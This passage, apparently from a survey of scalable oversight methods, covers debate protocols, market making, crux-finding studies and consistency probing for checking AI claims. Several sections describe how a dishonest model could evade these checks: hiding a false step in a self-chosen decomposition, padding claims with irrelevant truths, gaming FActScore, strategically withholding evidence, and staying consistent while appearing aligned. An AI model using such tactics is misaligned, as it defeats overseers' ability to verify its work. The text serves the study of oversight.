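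When the sample catches a wrong answer, the overseer has found a false leaf, but robustness means that this leaf alone can't have caused a false conclusion. The error may be a sign of many others in the record, or it may be a harmless slip. In the protocol, the prover can consult the same source of judgment as the overseer, so an honest prover makes no mistakes. A real model, however, would have to predict most of the human answers. Even if it predicted 99% of them correctly and reached the right conclusion, it would pass a check of 300 entries only 5% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches, which would require larger samples.

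*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making fragile computations robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking when every judgment must be right. Majority votes over evidence don't reduce that work in prover-estimator debate for the same reason.

A second version of the protocol doesn't need robustness and checks only one answer. It requires the source of answers to behave like a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at only a few points, so a single random check will almost certainly reveal a false set of answers. A database can be converted into this form, but human judgment probably can't, because the overseer has to check the formula at points that don't correspond to any question a person could answer.

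Both versions also require the overseer to have a description of the whole procedure, even if following it would take too long, so they don't apply when a model reaches its answer by a method that nobody can write down. The protocol's designers have not yet tested it with models, and they say it is an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for it.

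## Market-style methods: splitting a gap in probabilities

Most of the methods described so far look for a false step. They are harder to apply when the model and the overseer disagree only in degree, like the two parties who accepted the same 20 subclaims about a code change but put its safety at 82% and 44%. Forecasters handle such disagreements by splitting a probability into parts. For any claim A and subclaim C,

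P(A) = P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not C) × P(not C).

Two people who disagree about A must therefore disagree about how likely C is, about what C implies for A, or about both.

### Dividing the gap

Suppose A is the claim that a code change will cause an outage, and C is the claim that the overnight batch jobs run an older library. The model and the overseer agree that an outage has an 80% chance if C is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The model gives C a 10% chance, so its probability of an outage is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 12.5%. The overseer gives C a 60% chance, which makes the probability of an outage 50%. Their disagreement about C accounts for the whole gap of 37.5 percentage points. Once they look up the library version, they will agree on either 80% or 5%.

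The model could also reach 12.5% in other ways, and the table shows two of them.

| | Chance that C is true | Outage if C is true | Outage if C is false | Outage overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 60% | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Model that disagrees only about C | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Model that disagrees only about what C implies | 60% | 20% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| Model that disagrees about both | 10% | 35% | 10% | 12.5% |

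If the model disagrees only about what C implies, looking up the version doesn't help. The two sides would be 60 points apart if the library is old and 3.75 points apart if it isn't, which averages to the same 37.5. The overseer should instead test the changed function with the older library.

If the model and the overseer disagree about both the probability of C and the conditional probabilities, C's share of the gap depends on which we change first. If we start with the model's numbers and change only its probability of C to 60%, its probability of an outage rises from 12.5% to 25%, so C seems to explain a third of the gap. If we instead give the model the overseer's two conditional probabilities first, its probability of an outage stays at 12.5%. Changing its probability of C then closes the whole gap, so C seems to explain all of it. Averaging the two results gives C two thirds of the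 gap, but that figure doesn't predict what would happen if someone looked up the version.

The 20 subclaims have a similar problem. Raising the overseer's confidence in one of them from 96% to 99% adds 1.4 points if it is the first to change and 2.5 points if it is the last. Here logarithms remove the dependence on order, because they turn the product of 20 independent probabilities into a sum. Each subclaim then accounts for exactly a twentieth of the gap.

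### What the answer to a question is worth

An overseer with time for only one check needs to know what that check would achieve. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes, uses two measures of this.

Value of information is the amount by which a person expects the answer to C to reduce their uncertainty about A. Entropy measures that uncertainty, and for a probability *p* it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The overseer's 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. It would fall to 0.72 bits if C turned out to be true and 0.29 if C turned out to be false, or 0.55 on average, so C is worth 0.45 bits. Learning whether the outage will happen would be worth the full bit, so C is worth 45% as much.

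That figure is the same for all three models in the table because it depends only on the overseer's beliefs. The overseer can therefore learn a lot from a question without the two sides getting any closer.

Value of discrimination is the amount by which two people's disagreement about A should shrink when C is settled. Calculating it requires a single probability for C, so Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Odds of 1 to 9 and 3 to 2 combine to a probability of about 29%. For the model that disagrees about both, the gap will be 45 points if C is true and 5 points if it is false, or about 17 on average, so settling C should close 56% of the original gap. For the other two models, it should close 100% and 0%. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives somewhat different percentages. If settling a question should push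 people further apart, its value is negative and it is called a divergent crux.

### The search for cruxes about AI risk

The institute recruited people who already disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's views and proposed cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four for longer forecasts of about an hour.

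The answers were worth little, even to individual participants. The median worried participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%.

The best shared question was the one about whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI systems. The pair with the median result was a sceptic with the alias Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant with the alias Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's hardly moves, so they end up further apart. If evaluators don't, Yael's falls to 19.4%. The combined probability of a positive finding is 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. (The report's own figure of 21.5 matches the fall on its logarithmic scale.)

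Yael would expect no narrowing at all, because at Yael's 31.5% probability of a positive finding, the two possible estimates average to the original 22.9%, as the identity requires. The expected narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower probability of 15%. In the library example, by contrast, both sides expect to agree whatever the answer is, because they agree about what it implies.

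Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most valuable to the worried group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. Most sceptics would not change their minds either way. The question was also the strongest divergent crux, expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%. The sceptics' most valuable question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Such questions are informative, but they don't locate a disputed claim. Similarly, an overseer might learn a lot by asking whether a more experienced engineer would reject a code change, and still not know what was wrong with it.

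Value of information also gives little weight to unlikely answers. The sceptics' median estimate would rise to 1.3%, roughly ten times its usual level, if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. They gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so the question ranked low. This is a weakness when the other side is strategic. An overseer who is nearly certain that a code change can't delete customer data would rank that claim last, and a dishonest model could hide its false step there.

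A question's wording also affected how useful it was. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this had no value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended on who was judging.

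The calculations were also fragile. Participants estimated the risk if the answer was yes, and the researchers used the identity to work out the risk if the answer was no. Careless estimates can produce an impossible result. Someone who gives A a 20% chance, C a 50% chance, and A a 45% chance if C is true has implied that A has a −5% chance if C is false. Consistency probing is a deliberate search for such conflicts. Participants also gave no forecasts that depended on several answers at once, so nobody can add up the shares of different questions. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

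### Questions written by language models

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested in *CruxBench* whether language models can write valuable questions. They used 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as an estimate of the event's probability. For each question, eight models each read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should resolve within a given 30-day period. Another model determined whether and when each crux resolved. The score depended on how far the market price moved from the day before the crux resolved to the day after, and a crux that never resolved scored zero.

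A market shows only how the price moved after the actual answer, so nobody can calculate the value of a single crux this way. But the price movements give a fair estimate when averaged over many cruxes, as long as prices are as likely to be too high as too low.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007, and picking the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129. The only other models that did significantly better than random timing were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. More capable models generally wrote better cruxes. The test excluded the newest models because their training data might have contained the answers.

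Small differences in wording had large effects. One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrest of two suspects moved the market, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had adjusted, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

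A price can also move because of unrelated news on the same day. To check whether the scores were meaningful, Dai and colleagues gave the cruxes and their answers to three other models, which then forecast the original events. Claude's cruxes reduced the models' average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped less, apparently because many were about announcements of intentions instead of actions.

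### AI safety via market making

Polymarket can score a forecast because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Many claims an overseer cares about never resolve so clearly. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed scoring forecasts against the overseer's eventual opinion instead.

One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that the overseer, after seeing all the relevant information, will answer yes to a question. A second model, the trader, then writes whatever would move that estimate furthest. The predictor revises its estimate, and they repeat this until the estimate stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds. Training rewards the predictor for matching the final opinion and the trader for how far it moves the estimate each time.

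Suppose the question is whether to reject the code change, and the predictor starts at 12%. The trader points out that the batch jobs run an older library, and the estimate jumps to 80%. The trader now does best by pushing the estimate back down, so the trader reveals that engineers will upgrade those jobs before the change takes effect. The estimate falls to 30%, and nothing else the trader can find moves it much.

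The name comes from an analogy with a trader who bets in a market on an event they can influence. The trader makes the most money by taking the action that moves the event's true probability furthest from the current price. If the price is stable despite this, it must already account for everything the trader could do. In the proposal, the actions are arguments, so a stable estimate should reflect what the overseer would believe after hearing all of them.

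The largest movements show which information matters, in this example the library version and the planned upgrade. But Hubinger wanted the final answer, and proposed keeping the predictor and discarding the trader after training. An ideally trained predictor would output 30% immediately, so the user would get a probability without learning which claim it depended on.

The trader must also care only about its current message. A trader that plans ahead could hold back the news of the upgrade to earn a second reward for it, or release its evidence in small pieces. Hubinger considered this requirement an advantage, because he expected it to be easier to check that a model isn't planning several steps ahead than to check how far ahead it plans.

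Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version without training. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, also by prompting rather than training. They used the same model for both roles and took its judgment in place of the overseer's. They stopped after ten judgments or when the last three estimates were within 0.2 of each other. This rule is loose, since estimates of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled even though they are still rising and cross 0.5.

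On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, the procedure raised the average accuracy of the Qwen models by 6 to 10 points. The average for the GPT models changed by between −1 and 3 points, and both of OpenAI's open-weight models got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues assumed that the trader argued in good faith, and they did not test what happens when it lies.

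### Persuasion and missing context

The main objection to market making is that it finds what would persuade the overseer, even if it is false. Hubinger acknowledged that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial remedy, he proposed cross-examination, which rewards a trader for exposing an earlier trader's lie. This helps only if the trader can find the lie and the overseer can recognise it.

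True statements can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which one fact raises the probability of an event from 10% to 40%, and a second fact lowers it to 20%. A seller who knows both facts and is paid according to how much the buyer's forecast changes earns more by revealing only the first. Market making gives the trader a reason to reveal the second fact in the next round, but the overseer is still misled if the process stops too early or nobody else knows that fact.

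Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting a buyer of information get further information about each piece before paying for it. The buyer must also remember all of it when making the original decision. In their example, a person learns that raw legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy, and that boiling removes the toxins. Someone who uses the fact about boiling only to judge the warning about legumes, and then forgets it, will eat the rice. Their version of market making also covers decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts, though they call it imperfect.

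Another objection is that the arguments may have to be very long. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas here the overseer has to reach the right answer from the arguments shown. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and the overseer can check only one addition at a time. Two debaters could settle this in about ten steps by halving the list, as with the count of primes, but the trader would have to show about a thousand additions unless it cited the predictor's own totals for each half. Citing those totals works for sums because each half is a smaller problem, but in other subjects two wrong predictions might each be used to support the other.

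A useful test would compare how well a model does when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) develops such a measure. If the judge would believe a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage of honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The paper applies the measure to debate and to several kinds of one-sided persuasion, but not to market making.

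### Who settles the questions and who writes them

Paying forecasters according to facts protects them from persuasion, but it excludes claims that never resolve, such as whether code is easy to maintain. Such claims can still be used if both sides trust a panel to decide them. One question in the AI risk study was whether a theoretical solution to alignment would exist by 2030, as judged by experts the worried group chose. A yes would cut the median worried participant's estimate to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

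A real market also benefits from many traders with different information. A market on one subclaim of a code change might have only a few traders, possibly all copies of one model. If they share a mistake, the price will be stable but wrong, as in the agreement trap.

The choice of questions matters as much as how they are settled. In the AI risk study, participants and staff proposed ideas, and staff decided which to test. A coding model that writes its own subclaims could choose ones it and the overseer already agree on, or word them like the stricter Louvre question, so that the answer comes too late to matter. Calculating the value of each subclaim would show that many of these are useless, but it would not produce better ones.

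## Consistency probing: detecting a false claim by its conflict with others

In consistency probing, the overseer asks a model logically related questions and checks whether the answers can all be right. If they can't, at least one must be wrong. The impossible forecasts in the AI risk study show that this works even when nobody knows the right answers. The overseer doesn't need an opponent for the model, only a rule that the true answers must obey.

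Suppose A is the claim that the overnight batch jobs run an older library, and B is the claim that a code change will cause an outage. In three separate conversations, the model gives A a 70% chance, B an 80% chance if A is true, and both together a 40% chance. The first two answers imply a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) that both are true, so the three answers conflict.

### Scoring a conflict as a bet

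Gaps produced by different rules are hard to compare, so researchers convert them into money. They treat the model's probabilities as a bookmaker's prices and calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent (Andrews and Sarkar, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, 2026).

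In the example, the bettor buys a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true, and sells two other tickets. One pays 80 cents if A is true. The other pays $1 if B is true, but the bettor refunds its price instead if A is false. The table shows the bettor's gains and losses in cents.

| Bet | A and B true | A true, B false | A false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket on both for 40 | +60 | −40 | −40 |
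| Sell the ticket on A for 56 | −24 | −24 | +56 |
| Sell the ticket on B for 80 | −20 | +80 | 0 |
| Total | +16 | +16 | +16 |

The bettor always wins 16 cents, the gap between 56% and 40%. Larger bets would win more, so a score has to limit their size. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) has the bettor replace the model's probabilities with consistent ones. For each question, the bettor earns the logarithm of its own probability for the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the model's. The example scores 0.026, and a score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. A forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores about 0.01.

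The bettor's best replacements in the example are 64.5%, 74.3% and 47.9%. All three answers change because the calculation does not show which one was wrong.

### How often models contradict themselves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, began with chess, where programs already play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. For 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In another test, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at zero after Black played the move it had recommended. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

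Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of pairs of a question and its opposite, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. On questions that tested Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, GPT-4 had strong violations 59% of the time and GPT-3.5 69%. GPT-3.5 also made bail decisions for 1,560 real defendants. In 5% of cases, it denied bail but would have granted it if the same defendant had a worse criminal record.

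Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. o1-mini broke one of them, the rule in the batch-job example, on 41% of questions from forecasting sites and 66% of questions based on news articles. Forecasters that broke this rule less badly were also more accurate. The correlation between the violation score and the Brier score (lower is better for both) was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. With all ten rules combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Some rules predicted accuracy poorly. For the rule that compares a question with its opposite, the correlation on the news questions was −0.36.

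These correlations compare whole forecasters. They could help an overseer choose between two models, but they don't show which of one model's answers is false.

Newer models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about the next day's return on a stock, in 100 cases. They asked 14 overlapping questions in separate conversations, then calculated the profit that $1 of bets against a model's answers would guarantee. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Staking a third of a dollar on each of three bets against these answers would have guaranteed a profit of 1.1 cents. Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, but ranking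 the models by accuracy gave largely the same order as ranking them by profit, with a correlation of 0.91.

Andrews and Sarkar then studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. Irrelevant remarks in the question, such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", could make the conflicts between the model's answers about ten times as large. The conflicts almost disappeared when the model saw all 14 questions at once. An overseer should therefore ask related questions separately, as in the cross-examination of saved copies, because a model that sees them together can make its answers consistent.

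### One model questions another

A second model can come up with the related questions. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner model reads a factual claim by another model, asks that model questions about it, follows up on the answers, and decides whether the claim is correct. In one example, the examined model had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, but it answered Hymenaeus when the examiner asked who the god was.

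ChatGPT answered only 46% of the questions in the PopQA dataset correctly. Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT examine each of its answers three times and took the majority verdict. It rejected 84% of the false answers, and 87% of the answers it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure exposed only 36% of the false answers. Some rejections did not come from a conflict, because the examiner could use its own knowledge and the roughly 15% of examinations that ended without a clear verdict counted as rejections.

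Most of the method's failures occurred when the examined model repeated its mistake or supported it with other mistakes. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six), and said eight again when the examiner asked. In a sample of 96 examinations, about 80% of those in which the examiner accepted a false claim contained a wrong answer of this kind.

*Cross-Examiner* (2025) tests the explanation a model gives for an answer. The examiner writes yes-or-no questions, along with the replies the explanation implies. If the model replies differently, the overseer can see which part of the explanation the reply conflicts with, which a verdict of "incorrect" would not show.

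### What a conflict locates

A conflict shows that at least one claim in a set is wrong, but not which one. In the batch-job example, the overseer could remove the conflict by lowering the first answer to 50%, lowering the second to about 57%, or raising the third to 56%.

When a model has made many claims, the overseer first needs to find a small set that conflicts. A minimal conflicting set is a set of claims that can't all be true but become compatible if any one is dropped. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses such sets to help models correct their translations of problems into logic, and notes that the sets locate a conflict without revealing the right answer.

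Suppose a coding model has made 32 statements about a change, including three about the batch jobs and the libraries they run: the batch jobs call the new function, everything that calls the new function runs the new library, and the batch jobs run the old library. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that even very large sets of claims can pass every pairwise check and still conflict as a whole.

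To shrink the set, the overseer removes one statement and checks whether the other 31 still conflict. If they don't, the overseer puts it back. After the overseer has tried every statement, a minimal set remains. A faster method is to test half the statements at a time. Unlike in bisection of a computation, the overseer can't always discard one half, because the conflict may depend on statements from both. When it does, the overseer keeps one half fixed while shrinking the other. For a conflict among *k* of *N* statements, the number of checks grows with *k* log *N*, so finding three statements among a thousand takes a few dozen checks.

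A solver program can check whether claims in a formal language conflict, but a model has to judge claims in ordinary language. He et al. tested models on sets of about 30 claims with planted contradictions. On sets based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the valid claims when it had to pick out the largest consistent subset in one go, but 97% when it first narrowed down each conflict. On another dataset, with simpler conflicts, it did slightly better without the narrowing.

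In a minimal set of three conflicting statements, the overseer needs to check at most two, because if both are true, the third must be false. This works only if the overseer can check them. For example, it may be harder to find everything that calls a function than to look up a library version.

Further questions can make one answer look more suspicious. In the batch-job example, the overseer might ask for the chance that A is true and B is false. Suppose the model answers 30%. The 80% is now the only single answer whose removal makes the other three compatible, but it could still be right. If the right probability for A was 50%, the model may have overestimated it at 70% and then subtracted 40% to get the new answer. The 70% and 30% would then both be wrong, but their consistency with each other would make the correct 80% look like the error.

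Automatic repairs can make the same mistake. He et al. resolve every conflict they find by removing a small number of claims. If one true log entry contradicts three false statements, removing the log entry is the smallest repair. They warn that their method may suppress valid minority evidence.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used a solver to find conflicts among a model's answers to logic questions, then had the model revise its answers, changing as few earlier ones as possible. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%, but accuracy rose only from 80% to 85%. A majority vote over 20 answers to each question gave 86% accuracy, but only 63% of the sets were consistent.

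Minimal sets can also be very large. In the factoring example, the test showing that RSA-2048 isn't prime conflicts with all 100 subclaims about intervals together, but not with any 99 of them. The minimal set therefore includes every subclaim, and finding it doesn't help the overseer choose an interval to check. Consistency probing can't find the false step in an obfuscated argument of this kind.

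### Consistent errors and inconsistent honesty

A false account passes every consistency check if its parts fit together. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks. A dishonest coding model could likewise answer every question as if the batch jobs ran the new library. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could expose lies if it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for a long interrogation, but a more capable model may be better at maintaining a false account.

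The overseer can make this harder by including facts it has checked independently. If it has seen a log from last night that shows the old library in use, the false account conflicts with the log, and the error must be among the model's claims.

An honest model can also fail because its answers vary randomly. If it considers an event 50% likely but its stated probabilities vary by five points, it may give both the event and its opposite 55%, which is just enough to fail Paleka and colleagues' test. Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions, however, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

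Training on human writing can cause conflicts too. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a model that learns from two authors who disagree. Suppose 80% of the formal texts come from the author who affirms a claim, and 80% of the casual texts come from the one who denies it. A perfect imitator would assign the claim a probability of 80% in a formal conversation and 20% in a casual one. A bettor could buy a dollar ticket on the claim for 20 cents in the casual conversation and sell it for 80 cents in the formal one, making 60 cents. The model has already learned its data exactly, so more data of the same kind would not remove the conflict.

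Developers could train models to avoid such conflicts, but the errors may remain. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on others or more accurate. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a bettor that searched for conflicts. Conflicts between claims and their opposites fell by a factor of about 100, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers. A penalty for poorly calibrated probabilities fixed this without reducing accuracy, but the training didn't correct factual errors. A 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly consistent partly by being nearly certain about most questions.

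A simpler form of training rewards a model when its repeated answers to the same question agree. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), long training of this kind raised the reward sharply while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) also found that agreement rose without a matching rise in accuracy. Encouraging more varied answers only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouragement that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority.

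*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent, but acknowledges that this could produce a model that consistently appears aligned under scrutiny while pursuing other goals. An overseer could keep some consistency rules out of training and use them only for testing. That should work if training improves consistency only on the rules it includes, as Paleka and colleagues mostly found. But in Dragonevskiy's experiments, the improvement carried over to a more complex rule left out of training, so the rules kept for testing might also stop revealing errors.

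## Who should choose the decomposition

In consistency probing, the overseer chooses the questions. In most forms of debate, the model under scrutiny splits its own claim, as the coding model did when it defended its change with three subclaims. Having the model split the claim is convenient because it usually has the best information about its own work, but it also lets a dishonest model control which parts of that work anyone checks.

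### The argument that a model can hide the crux

The case against letting a model split its own claim has four premises:

1. The model chooses the split.
2. For some false claims, it can choose a split with a false step that nobody can find at reasonable cost.
3. The judge can't tell such a split from an honest one.
4. Training rewards the model when nobody refutes its argument.

If all four hold, the model can earn rewards for false claims by splitting them in this way. It doesn't need to know where the false step is or intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

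The premises show that a model has the opportunity, but not that it will use it. Training can reinforce such splits only if the model already produces some. Nobody has shown a model learning to produce them, or measured how many false claims have a split of this kind.

Developers can directly change who splits the claim and what the training rewards. They have less control over whether a false step can stay hidden and whether a judge would notice it, since these depend on the question and the judge.

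### What each method gives up

In refereed delegation and doubly-efficient debate, a program or a set of written instructions fixes the steps, so the model doesn't choose the split. This works only if someone can write the whole task as a procedure, and the model can't use shortcuts that nobody can judge. The single-prover protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* has the same limitations.

Consistency probing and the search for cruxes about AI risk also take the choice away by having people or a second model write the questions. This works for almost any subject, but the questions may miss the source of the disagreement. In the AI risk study, even the best shared question would have narrowed the gap only slightly.

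Another approach is to make sure that someone can find the false step. The original debate proposal did this by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Training a critic depends on the critic finding errors, which even strong models often fail to do. A proof assistant checks every step, but someone has to translate the claim into a formal language, and if a model does this, it can hide the error in the translation. Li and colleagues reject splits that are too sensitive so that a random search will work, but this also rejects true arguments in which every step matters.

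Prover-verifier games are designed to make honest and dishonest arguments look different to a weak judge. They require known answers during training, reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, and may not prepare the verifier for errors that the author can't find either.

Prover-estimator debate changes the reward so that an argument isn't rewarded merely because the estimator can't refute it. The drawback is that the overseer may learn only that a claim is doubtful, not why.

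All four premises still hold under two methods, debate and market making. OpenAI's 2020 debate rules stop a debater from changing its meaning or avoiding a question, but not from splitting a claim so that the flaw is hard to find. In market making, a false argument still influences the overseer if the trader can't find anything wrong with it.

### How much the split matters

Researchers who build automated fact-checkers have measured how much a verdict depends on how the text is split into claims. In a typical system, one model splits the text into short claims, a search finds evidence about each, and a second model, the verifier, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The system then combines the results. Most of these tests used texts that nobody had written to exploit the splitter, so they show how much the split matters even without a strategic model.

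In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) applied three splitting methods to the same ChatGPT answers to factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false texts equal weight, was 67.3% with the best splitting method, 57.9% with the worst, and 65.3% with no splitting. The worst method produced almost nine claims per answer, while the others produced about five. Splitting tended to help weak verifiers, because short claims are easier to check. Strong verifiers gained less, and the errors that splitting introduced still reduced their accuracy.

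Some of those errors would help a dishonest model. One text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter plane, ended by saying that the plane's success would depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. One method left that sentence out. Another turned part of it into "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs" of the military, which leaves out what the factor affects.

A split can also be too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases in which a statement with several parts stayed whole and the verifier accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts. The rule for combining the verdicts on subclaims matters too. *DecMetrics* (2025) counted a text as supported only if every subclaim was, and performance fell slightly. A true text can fail under this rule because one unimportant detail is hard to verify.

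Many splitting errors are harmless. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers about animal health, examined 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. This is reassuring about a competent splitter with nothing to gain, but it is weak evidence about a model that benefits from a bad split.

### The possible choosers

A good chooser can find a useful split, has no reason to pick a misleading one, and produces pieces the overseer understands. None of the candidates does well on all three.

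The model that gave the answer is usually the most competent to decompose it, but has the worst incentive. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model can exploit a score based on subclaims. It used FActScore, which measures the share of a text's subclaims that a reference source supports. Biographies by a small model, Mistral 7B, scored 54%. After the researchers tuned the model to state obvious facts, such as "a footballer plays in a football league", the score rose to 83%. Tuning it to repeat easy facts in different words gave 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82% by stating obvious facts.

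The researchers then built a filter that keeps only informative subclaims and drops any that another subclaim implies. With the filter, Mistral's obvious biographies scored 36% and its repetitive ones 22%, while GPT-2's obvious ones scored less than 1%. Mistral's ordinary biographies still scored 50%.

A filter for obvious facts doesn't catch facts that are informative but irrelevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for the share of supported facts raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. But the new answers beat the original model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

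In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran this method with a tenth of the training and did not reproduce its gains. They found that a biography's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in it. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, but the share was at least as large for the other methods that produced long answers. The rerun therefore shows that the reward favors padding, but not that the model learned to pad.

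Padding a decomposition with irrelevant true subclaims inflates a score based on the share that are true. If one of ten subclaims is false, the score is 90%, and adding 90 true ones raises it to 99%. If the larger claim requires every subclaim to be true, it stays false, but the padding makes the false subclaim harder to find. Checking one subclaim at random finds it 1% of the time instead of 10%.

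An equally able opponent could split the claim about as well as the model and would gain by exposing errors, but it would also gain by making true claims look false. Suppose an honest model claims that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and its opponent splits the possible factors into 100 ranges and asks which range contains one. The model can't identify the range, even though its claim is true. Letting the opponent choose the split therefore threatens completeness, just as letting the model choose it threatens soundness.

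The overseer could choose the decomposition, since it has no reason to mislead itself and normally understands questions that it wrote. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, works this way. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can give the improved model harder subquestions, so the two should be able to answer harder questions each round.

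Debate requires less of the overseer than amplification does, as Rohin Shah explains in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Both rely on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into easier ones. Amplification needs a strong version of this idea, in which the overseer can find the right split. Debate needs only a weaker version, in which a right split exists and the overseer can check it, because the debating models have to find it.

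People can split claims when they already know a lot about the answer. For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, trained annotators split more than 1,000 political claims into yes-or-no questions. But for each claim, they had a paragraph by professional fact-checkers who had already investigated it, which an overseer with a new question would not have.

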